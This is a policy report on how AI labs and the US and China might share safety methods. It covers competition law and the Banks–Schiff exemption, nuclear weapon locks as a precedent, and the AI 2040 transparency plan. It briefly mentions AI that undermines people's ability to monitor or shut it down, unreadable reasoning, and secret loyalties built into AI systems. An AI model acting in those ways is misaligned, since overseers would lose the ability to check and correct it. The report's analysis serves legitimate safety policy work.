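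By autumn 2026, OpenAI was reporting that models had become increasingly difficult to monitor as they grew more capable. In the same statement, which set out the limits it wants for superintelligence, it proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds, and that the test for going beyond the first should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI thus publicly endorsed the aim of the joint paper, but it proposed the limits for all developers and did not promise to stop alone.

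OpenAI's reason is the one in the three-company example. It said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. OpenAI did not quantify this, and companies have an interest in emphasising their own sacrifices. Still, another lab could copy the pause without learning any secret, though it would face the same kind of competitive disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which could make such sacrifices easier to bear if it persuades competitors to make them together.

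## Proposals for pooling safety research, and competition law

The exchanges labs have tried so far are not binding and leave out training methods. Some companies and their chief executives have proposed going further. Most of their proposals require competitors to agree on how they build or release their products, and such agreements are suspect under American competition law.

### What each proposal would pool

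OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the broadest promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Assistance could include staff, code, computing power and alignment methods, which would be a larger direct transfer than any that labs are known to have tried. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, objects that the charter does not define a value-aligned project or specify how close to AGI the project must be. OpenAI would have to judge both itself, and Felstead suggests that it may never act on the clause.

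Under OpenAI's charter, the laggard leaves the race and helps the leader, whereas in the deal that Stafford and Trager modelled, the leader shares technology with a laggard that leaves. The race models suggest that the charter's arrangement would lower the risk by removing a competitor and lengthening the lead. But the help would also speed up development of the most powerful system, and the benefit depends on OpenAI having chosen a careful leader.

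The proposals of 2026 are mainly about tests and standards. In July, Demis Hassabis called for the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the organisation could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large tests. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokerage firms and disciplines those that break them. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a similar regulator that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

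Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September, they had decided to go ahead without the government. They now plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information first reported from unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined.

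FINRA gets its power from the law. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. A careless developer could stay out of a voluntary body that had no government oversight.

Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, proposed common limits as well as common tests in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. A model that showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, would have to pass certain alignment tests before the company developed or released it further. The companies might also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei also called for independent evaluators, from organisations such as METR,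 to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to admitting them whatever its competitors do.

OpenAI wants to base the shared capability thresholds it proposed in November partly on perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word. It calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". To help establish a common measure, it published its own progress on perplexity over time, despite what it called the figures' "competitive sensitivity". Other companies can compare themselves with OpenAI only if they test on the same text, because perplexity depends heavily on the text.

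Publishing these figures reveals how fast OpenAI is progressing without explaining how to match it. The race models give conflicting results on whether that is safer, and a company that discovers it is behind may cut corners to catch up.

| Proposal | What developers would pool | Who could join | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Potentially everything, including methods and staff | One project close to AGI that OpenAI considers careful | OpenAI |
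| Hassabis's testing organisation | Money, and access to models before release | Developers of the most powerful systems | The organisation |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to begin with | Certified auditors, with enforcement undecided |
| Amodei's checkpoints | Standards and limits on development | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Evaluators inside each company, under a separate step |
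| OpenAI's thresholds | A measure of progress and criteria for going further | All frontier developers | Undecided |

Apart from the charter, none of these proposals requires a company to hand over a training method. Standards could still spread methods by giving developers a reason to adopt them. In the worked example, a method that only 10 per cent of rivals would adopt removes 0.35 points of risk. If a checkpoint raised adoption to 80 per cent, because rivals could not release their models without the method or something equally good, the method would remove about 2.8 points. This would matter most for methods with an alignment tax, since developers already adopt the ones that improve their products.

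### How American law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or simply limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

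Antitrust law counts an agreement's benefits to competition, so an agreement to prevent disasters is hard to justify under it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that public safety justifications tend to do poorly even under the rule of reason.

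The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, because the first resembles an agreement to restrict output. A court that saw the first as nothing more than that would probably condemn it, whatever its purpose.

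OpenAI's charter has the same weakness. Felstead thinks a decision to stop competing might be lawful if OpenAI made it alone, since Section 1 applies only to agreements. But OpenAI could hardly assist another project without that project's consent, and under the charter the two would work out the terms. That might amount to an agreement that one of them will stop making a product. By the same logic, OpenAI took much less risk by publishing the perplexity figures on its own initiative than it would have by exchanging them privately with Google.

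The legal risk therefore varies with what companies pool. According to the law firm article on Mondaq about AI companies and antitrust, exchanging incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques closely resembles ordinary cybersecurity work. Discussions of unreleased capabilities, training budgets or release dates are closer to the choices on which companies are supposed to compete. Felstead suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Neither company has said so, and both also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

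These rules most restrict the agreements that could offset a capability spillover. In the worked example, sharing a method removes about 1.7 points of risk, and a two-month spillover adds back one point. If both developers also agreed to delay their next models by two months and spent the time on safety work, they could in principle keep the full 1.7-point reduction. Sharing the method would probably be lawful, but the delay is the kind of agreement a court might rule illegal outright.

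### The protections companies already have

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research ventures, which can include theoretical analysis, experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research results. Felstead explains that courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and that the Act limits successful plaintiffs to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. If a joint project unlawfully made customers $100 million worse off, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Two labs could presumably set up a joint project under these terms on, say, detecting deception in language models.

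The Act does not protect agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow limits on output that are tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and that expire or undergo review. Just Security adds that the Act suits formal projects better than urgent ones. A researcher who discovers a new jailbreak on a Friday might want to call a colleague at another company, but lawyers would need far longer than a weekend to draw up a contract and notify the government.

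Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review, a statement of whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Reviews often take months. The Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed the withdrawal. In 2026 the two agencies invited comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, and several other organisations urged them to cover AI safety and security specifically.

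Supporters of new guidance cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. They issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. The statement dealt with technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways of defending against it, which is very different from information about prices, output or business plans.

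Twenty months later, in 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts this kind of sharing from the antitrust laws. The Act gave companies firmer protection than a statement by federal agencies, which courts may find persuasive but which does not stop customers from suing or state governments from enforcing their own laws. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of the law. The article does not show how much more they shared afterwards, so the precedent is better evidence that such a law can pass than that it increases sharing.

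### The Banks–Schiff exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is a bill that applies the 2015 approach to AI. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, with a Republican and a Democrat sponsoring it in the House. It lists six kinds of danger:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
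- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- weaknesses that would let outsiders gain access and cause these harms, or let one of the four countries in

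The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance, including software, data and staff, on a list of dangers such as a loss of human control. One lab could send another the code for an alignment technique, along with the engineers who understand it, if the technique dealt with one of those dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers much less. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce these risks. Such agreements are much harder to defend under existing law.

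The protection applies only if companies act in good faith and for a listed security purpose, with at most an "insubstantial part" of what they do serving any other aim. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they met the good-faith and purpose conditions. Information sharing would not excuse price fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts.

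These conditions would be hard to meet for a method like RLHF. Suppose one lab gives another a training technique that makes models less likely to evade monitoring and also better at following instructions. The recipient trains its next product with it, and customers like the result. Its lawyers could argue that the commercial gain was only a side effect, but a plaintiff could call it a second purpose, and nobody knows which argument a court would accept. Cautious lawyers would first approve warnings, tests and methods with little spillover. The bill might discourage the riskiest transfers, but also those that a rival would be most eager to adopt.

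No regulator would have to approve an exchange in advance, but companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay. The confidential notice would name the danger and the scope of the restriction. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes this duty as applying to any coordinated action, which is broader than the text of the bill. The government could ask a court to stop a delay or exchange that violated antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the government showed that their actions were likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer overtake them.

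In early December 2026 the exemption was not law, and its route through Congress was unclear. Representative Bob Latta had offered a very similar provision in June as an addition to the annual defence policy bill, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. An unnamed source in a mid-September Bloomberg report, carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), said that the Banks–Schiff proposal had become part of the defence legislation. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations, though the headline refers only to their having sought one.

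The defence bill's own future was also uncertain and politically complicated after Democrats won control of both chambers in November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the bill on 1 December, with much of the attention on restrictions on chip exports. If Congress leaves the exemption out, its supporters will have to introduce it again in January. They may find the new Congress receptive, since Schiff will be in the majority and George Whitesides, the exemption's Democratic sponsor in the House, co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety.

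### Is an exemption needed?

Supporters of an exemption say fear of antitrust law stops useful cooperation that might well be legal. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' caution as a central reason companies don't collaborate more. The article's writers are not neutral, since they helped develop the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. The most specific evidence comes from Meserole, who told Congress that Frontier Model Forum members had discussed how to detect rivals copying their models, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

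Some useful measures would also require companies to act together as well as exchange information. If several companies have comparable new models, a rival can copy from whichever one is easiest to reach, so a company that limits access to trusted customers achieves little unless the others do the same. Similarly, an executive order asks companies for a voluntary 30-day government review before release, and a company that offered 90 days on its own might lose customers to faster competitors. An agreement among the companies would solve both problems, but it might look like a restriction on output.

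Others think existing law is enough. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety, and compared their cooperation to that of airlines. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Department of Justice's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, invited labs to bring him specific concerns, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

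Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of cooperation. Kanter and Lehane are probably right that labs can lawfully exchange warnings about vulnerabilities or do joint research. Amodei wanted government mediation or antitrust waivers for some kinds of coordination on the pace of development, which carry far more legal risk. By October the request had grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

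Fear of antitrust law also cannot explain why companies keep alignment techniques to themselves. A company that publishes a method on its own initiative has made no agreement with a competitor, so antitrust law hardly applies. OpenAI published its step-by-step labels in this way, and the labs have tested each other's models and exchanged jailbreaks without an antitrust exemption. Commercial advantage better explains most of the remaining secrecy. An exemption could make it easier to share unpublished work privately, but companies would still need a reason to share it.

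### Would an exemption entrench the leaders?

Ferguson said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use both to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies setting them. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers share the concern.

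An exemption from competition law is more likely to entrench the leading developers if it is combined with expensive compulsory rules. If three leaders agreed only to slow down, smaller companies would have time to catch up. But suppose the leaders design a certification that costs $20 million for each new model, and the government makes it compulsory. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on one certificate, while a company with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. The leaders might also choose tests that their own models already pass.

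Sharing methods within a closed group could entrench the leaders too. RLHF reached everyone because its developers published it. If the three largest labs had shared it only with one another, they would have had better products than outsiders, and less careful developers would have stayed as unsafe as before. Just Security points out that the bill would protect small companies as well as the Forum's members. But the bill would only allow small companies to join an exchange, not require anyone to admit them, and a lab has little reason to invite a company with nothing to offer.

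Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. A standards body could give smaller companies and independent experts votes on its rules, publish the tests it requires and charge fees in proportion to revenue. Members could publish any safety method they exchange unless it had a large spillover into capabilities. The reports on the Standards Authority do not make clear who would vote or pay, so it is too early to say whether Gomez's objection applies to it.

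### Agreements that members can verify

An exemption from competition law would let companies legally promise one another to be careful, but it would not show whether they kept the promise. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in September, can set an example, but competitors have little reason to follow if they doubt that it has stopped. They may suspect that it paused only one project, or that it needed the time for repairs anyway.

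Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that it could verify, according to a later Lawfare article by Felstead. This offer requires nothing of Anthropic until such verification exists. It would also lapse if one serious competitor refused, which makes it less demanding than it sounds.

Evaluators inside each company could supply some of the missing evidence by confirming to competitors that a lab had stopped a training run or was using a required safety method, without revealing the method itself. Holland & Knight note that companies can admit evaluators without coordinating with one another, so this does not depend on an antitrust exemption. The evaluators would need access to all of a company's computing power, including what it rents from others, because the company could otherwise continue the work elsewhere.

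## Nuclear weapon locks and cooperation between rival states

Unlike companies, rival governments usually have no court or regulator to turn to when a partner breaks a promise, and they also have to consider that the partner may become an enemy in war. Even so, they have sometimes helped each other with safety. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons.

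### The lock the United States gave away

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating without authorisation, so a thief or mutinous officer might get hold of a working warhead and still be unable to use it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, where many of the weapons were close to allied troops.

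An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as deadly to Americans as a deliberate one, so the United States had reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. Bucknall and colleagues write that it could share the basic designs because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. This was closer to publishing a paper than to direct transfer, since Soviet engineers could understand the idea without visiting an American laboratory.

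The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares the Soviet case with later American dealings with China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. In the 1990s China asked for help with similar locks, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. After September 2001 the United States gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision equipment and training to help protect its arsenal, but not the locks. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that American officials had cited legal restrictions. Pakistani officials were also wary of American devices, which they suspected might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

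The United States cooperated much more closely with Russia. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and in 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads.

Ding argues that whether states share a technology depends on its complexity as well as on politics. Early locks were more or less separate devices, which an engineer could describe without describing the bomb. Later locks were built into the warhead's electronics, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Fitting one well depends on the particular warhead's design, so the two sides would have to discuss designs that both want to keep secret. Much of the necessary skill is also hard to write down and passes between people who work together. A government can therefore share a simple device whenever it decides to, but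 sharing a complex one also requires scientists who already know and trust each other, as the Americans and Russians did by the mid-1990s.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and that kind of suspicion might have blocked the sharing of even a simple device. It is also unclear how much the help to the Soviet Union achieved. The Soviet leadership kept tight control over its weapons and had its own reasons to want locks, so it might have developed them anyway.

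### Where AI methods fall on the scale

Some AI safety methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable, are as easy to explain as the early locks. Others are more like the later locks because they may involve sensitive information. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid or telephone network, for example, researchers may need to know in detail how that network works and where it is weak. Bucknall and colleagues think few governments would disclose this to a rival.

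Nuclear weapon locks are an imperfect comparison for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is easy to explain because its loss function fits on one line, but it also gives a developer that adopts it a better product. American officials did not have to worry that a lock would help the Soviet Union build a more powerful bomb. With an AI method, a government has to consider what else the recipient could do with it, as well as how hard it is to explain.

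Using RLHF well takes more than understanding it. OpenAI's first version took about nine months, and a foreign laboratory could develop its own faster by talking to people who had done it before. But visitors learning how a company supervises its labellers would probably also learn something about how it trains its best models.

The closest AI equivalent of a permissive action link may be protection for model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could develop common technical standards for securing weights while each keeps its own security measures confidential. Governments already do something similar in cryptography, agreeing on international standards and building their own secure systems to meet them. Following a weight-security standard would make a Chinese company's weights harder for criminals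 to steal without making its models more capable.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also draws on the example of the locks. It accepts that the United States may want, in its own interest, to make its competitors' AI safer, but warns against advancing Chinese capabilities in the process. It suggests that avoiding technical cooperation and concentrating on procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents may be safer. That would rule out sharing most alignment techniques, including some that would do little to advance capabilities, such as advice about readable reasoning.

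RAND also concludes from the nuclear case that experts who have worked together before can make later cooperation possible. American and Chinese AI researchers already have a good deal of such contact. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and academics seldom know how frontier companies train their models.

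Contact can also spread capabilities. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical and greatly advanced the field. The laboratory was not set up as a safety exchange, and its results show how much capability can come from ordinary scientific openness.

Contact between experts can also fade. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security. The two countries had jointly opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing ten years earlier. Experts met there unofficially in July 2026, partly to continue the dialogue.

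### Which research rivals could safely do together

Bucknall and colleagues assess how much each of four kinds of joint safety research would expose a state to four risks. Joint work could speed up dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm.

| Area of research | Speeding up the field | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Opportunity for harm |
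|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Unlikely, unless a check reveals unknown abilities | Avoidable if checks cover only what both sides know | Possible, for example through visits to data centres | A partner could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Very little | Minimal | Little, if the drafters avoid sensitive subjects | Little directly, though states may bend the rules in their favour |
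| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possible, but perhaps small | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or hidden weaknesses |
| Evaluations (tests of ability and safety) | Indirect, since a test can become a target | Possible, through ways to get more out of a model | High for cyberattacks, low for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

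They conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on, but they do not advise against working on the other areas. Sharing software for running tests, for instance, seems less risky to them than sharing the most sensitive tests.

Verification is relatively safe because it checks an existing claim. For example, if two countries agreed to limit the computing power used in a training run, inspectors could confirm compliance without learning what the model can do or how its developers trained it. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements during the Cold War.

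Verification still has weaknesses. Inspectors may learn which security systems a data centre uses, and a partner that helps design the checking equipment could leave itself a way to pass the check while cheating. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American locks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Much of the technology is also immature. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models, and hardware for reporting how much computing a company uses is at an early stage.

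A protocol adds little safety if nobody follows it. Verification can show whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but only if the rivals have already made one.

The paper cites RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance, but does not assess whether rivals should share training methods. A government that accepted all of the paper's judgements would still have to decide for itself whether to share future techniques of this kind.

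### Plan A: show each other almost everything

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the United States and China open nearly all of their AI research, instead of sharing only what is safe to share. It sets out this proposal, called Plan A, in a detailed scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the means as slower research, more transparency from AI labs, and power spread across more companies and countries.

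The plan depends on joint regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which American officials come to believe they have lost control of the race. Analysts tell them that if the United States slowed down alone, China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. The president therefore proposes common rules, and China agrees.

#### Who would see what

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes how this "total research transparency" would work. Technology companies would still own and run their data centres, but would separate those used to develop AI from those used to serve customers. The development centres of several companies would share large campuses. Auditors and monitoring devices from both governments would check that each company recorded its work there.

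The records would go into two internal databases. One would contain model weights, some training data and a few other secrets, and no human could look at it directly, not even the company's own researchers. The other would contain everything else, such as code, instructions to AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. Members of the public could request material from the second database, and anything that left the campus would go into a public database. The public could also buy computing power on the campus and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as company researchers.

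To protect the weights, the campus would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte per second and auction the capacity. At that speed, copying the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at roughly one byte each, would take more than eleven days, and the public record would contain every byte. Sending a one-page description of a new algorithm would take a few thousandths of a second. The limit can therefore slow the theft of a model, but it does almost nothing to keep an algorithm secret.

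Ordinary customers would keep more privacy than researchers. Companies could run chatbots and most business services without storing conversations, as long as the models were behind the frontier. They would have to keep records when AI worked in dangerous areas, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. AI systems that help develop other AI systems would stay on the research campuses under special controls.

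The supplement compares this arrangement with three more closed ones and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak from each.

| Proposal | What could leave the research data centres | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not model weights, except to customer data centres | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both sides, researchers, and weights sent to customer data centres | About 47% |
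| Algorithmic security | Only weights sent to customer data centres, with staff kept on site | About 14% |
| Shutdown of large-scale AI research | Nothing new to leak | Not applicable |

The supplement describes these as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts. If, for example, the legal projects made their algorithms eight times as efficient (three doublings) and a secret project obtained the estimated share of those doublings, the secret project's algorithms would become about four times as efficient under total transparency, 2.7 times under filtered transparency and 1.3 times under algorithmic security. Much of the leakage would happen even under filtered transparency, because researchers would remember what they had seen after they went home.

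The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Officials who regulate AI today have to rely heavily on technical advice from company employees, who have an obvious conflict of interest. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could point out mistakes. To limit what a secret project could gain, the plan would slow the invention of new algorithms and get most improvements from larger training runs. A secret project can copy an algorithm from a description, but it still needs the chips for a larger run.

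#### Openness as a brake on racing

According to the supplement, an AI company's main advantage is knowing algorithms that its competitors do not. If everyone could see new algorithms immediately, companies would have less reason to rush to find them. For example, it says companies now have a reason to research models that reason in a form people cannot read, because a competitor might develop them first. Under total transparency, a company could see that nobody else was researching them and would know that anything it discovered would also help its competitors.

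This works best when the advantage comes from keeping a secret. In the earlier example, three companies could each save $200 million a year in computing expenses by using unreadable reasoning. A company could publish its method and still save the money. The others would probably follow, and all three would lose more in safety than they saved. For cases like this, Plan A would need an enforceable ban, which total transparency would make much easier to police.

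Gan's race model, in which labs slow down once they all publish their findings immediately, offers some support for the broader argument. The model omits foreign rivals and relies on publication. In theory, Plan A would address both weaknesses, because it includes China and lets outsiders see research in progress without waiting for publication.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's Alignment Forum announcement, thinks the plan overstates this effect because the first company to use a discovery would still have an advantage. That seems right, although the advantage would be smaller. Even OpenAI needed about three months to repeat its own work on RLHF. Competitors that could watch an experiment might start copying it before it finished, but they would still need time, staff and chips.

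#### What the leader would give up

Under Plan A, the leading companies and the United States would lose most of their algorithmic lead. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because one company or government would find it harder to use advanced AI to dominate everyone else. Other countries' companies could catch up, and more alignment researchers would have access to the latest models.

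A lead can also give a developer time to take precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a front-runner with no advantage over its rivals takes none. Plan A is meant to replace the lead with rules that nobody can secretly break. If the agreement collapsed after the algorithms were public, several developers would be similarly capable and free to race, the situation that worries Bostrom.

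In the earlier winner-only example, the careful developer has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the overall risk is 6.4 per cent. If total transparency gave the two developers equal chances, the overall risk would rise to 8 per cent. To bring it back to 6.4 per cent, the rules would have to reduce the rival's own risk from 12 to 8.8 per cent, a cut of just over a quarter. The safety method in the worked example cuts it by 30 per cent, but the rival has only an even chance of adopting it voluntarily. If inspection made adoption nearly certain, that method alone would slightly more than make up for the careful developer's lost lead.

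Plan A shares both safety and capability methods and relies on governments to restrict dangerous research afterwards. This avoids having to sort the two kinds of method before sharing them, a problem that has divided interpretability researchers. The same commenter objects that a newly published technique could make an existing open-weight model, which anyone can download, dangerous. Regulators could ban further work on the technique but could not make people forget it, and they might not recognise the danger until somebody had published the result.

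Another commenter points out that governments cannot reverse total transparency if it turns out badly, which is a reason to prefer plans they can amend. This favours starting with the filtered version, because governments could open the records further once they had seen how the system worked but could never take back a published algorithm. The AI Futures Project estimates that filtering would reduce leakage by only 20 percentage points while losing some of the benefit of public criticism.

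The plan would also weaken the commercial incentive for research. This is the aim for dangerous capability work, but it could harm the development of safety methods, because a company that paid to develop one would have to give it to competitors at once. The supplement predicts that outside researchers would more than fill the gap because they would have access to the best models. This is plausible for interpretability and testing, but somebody would still have to pay for work as expensive as RLHF was in its early years.

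### Ajeya Cotra's assessment

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) judges the proposal from her experience at METR, where she had just helped produce a report on loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions for the report.

METR had to connect every question clearly to the risk that AI systems would pursue aims their developers had not intended. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, but it could ask whether the company used models that reasoned in an unreadable form. All four companies said they did not. Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the full material. When more people saw it, they raised many considerations that the group had missed.

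Cotra therefore thinks total transparency would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Researchers would not need to know in advance which facts would matter. If a company violated a vague principle, outsiders with technical knowledge could notice and object, and researchers at competing companies would be the best informed and most motivated to do so. Companies would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments or armies might use.

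She doubts that it will happen. The plan would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to surrender a large part of its lead over China. The United States would keep an advantage in computing power, though she notes that Plan A would probably shrink that too. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop, and is particularly keen on placing evaluators inside companies.

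Her account is good evidence that a questionnaire is a poor way to learn about a company's risks. It is weaker evidence for publishing everything, because auditors with full access could also ask open-ended questions. But they would lack a wide range of people to discuss the answers with, and the surprises METR encountered after the redactions suggest this matters. A middle course would be to admit researchers from several competing companies and both countries, although Plan A's estimates imply that they would leave with nearly half of the algorithmic progress in their heads.

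### What the United States and China have agreed

Official cooperation between the United States and China has not gone nearly this far. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two countries' leaders first discussed AI when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. Their governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed a danger that both countries recognised and did not require either to explain how its systems worked.

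In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends using the government's dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Bucknall and colleagues rate guidelines and verification as the two easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on, though a commitment to slow down would be far harder to negotiate than the guidelines.

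After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States said both sides had agreed to the name, but China said only that it valued the American use of the term. In its own statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November.

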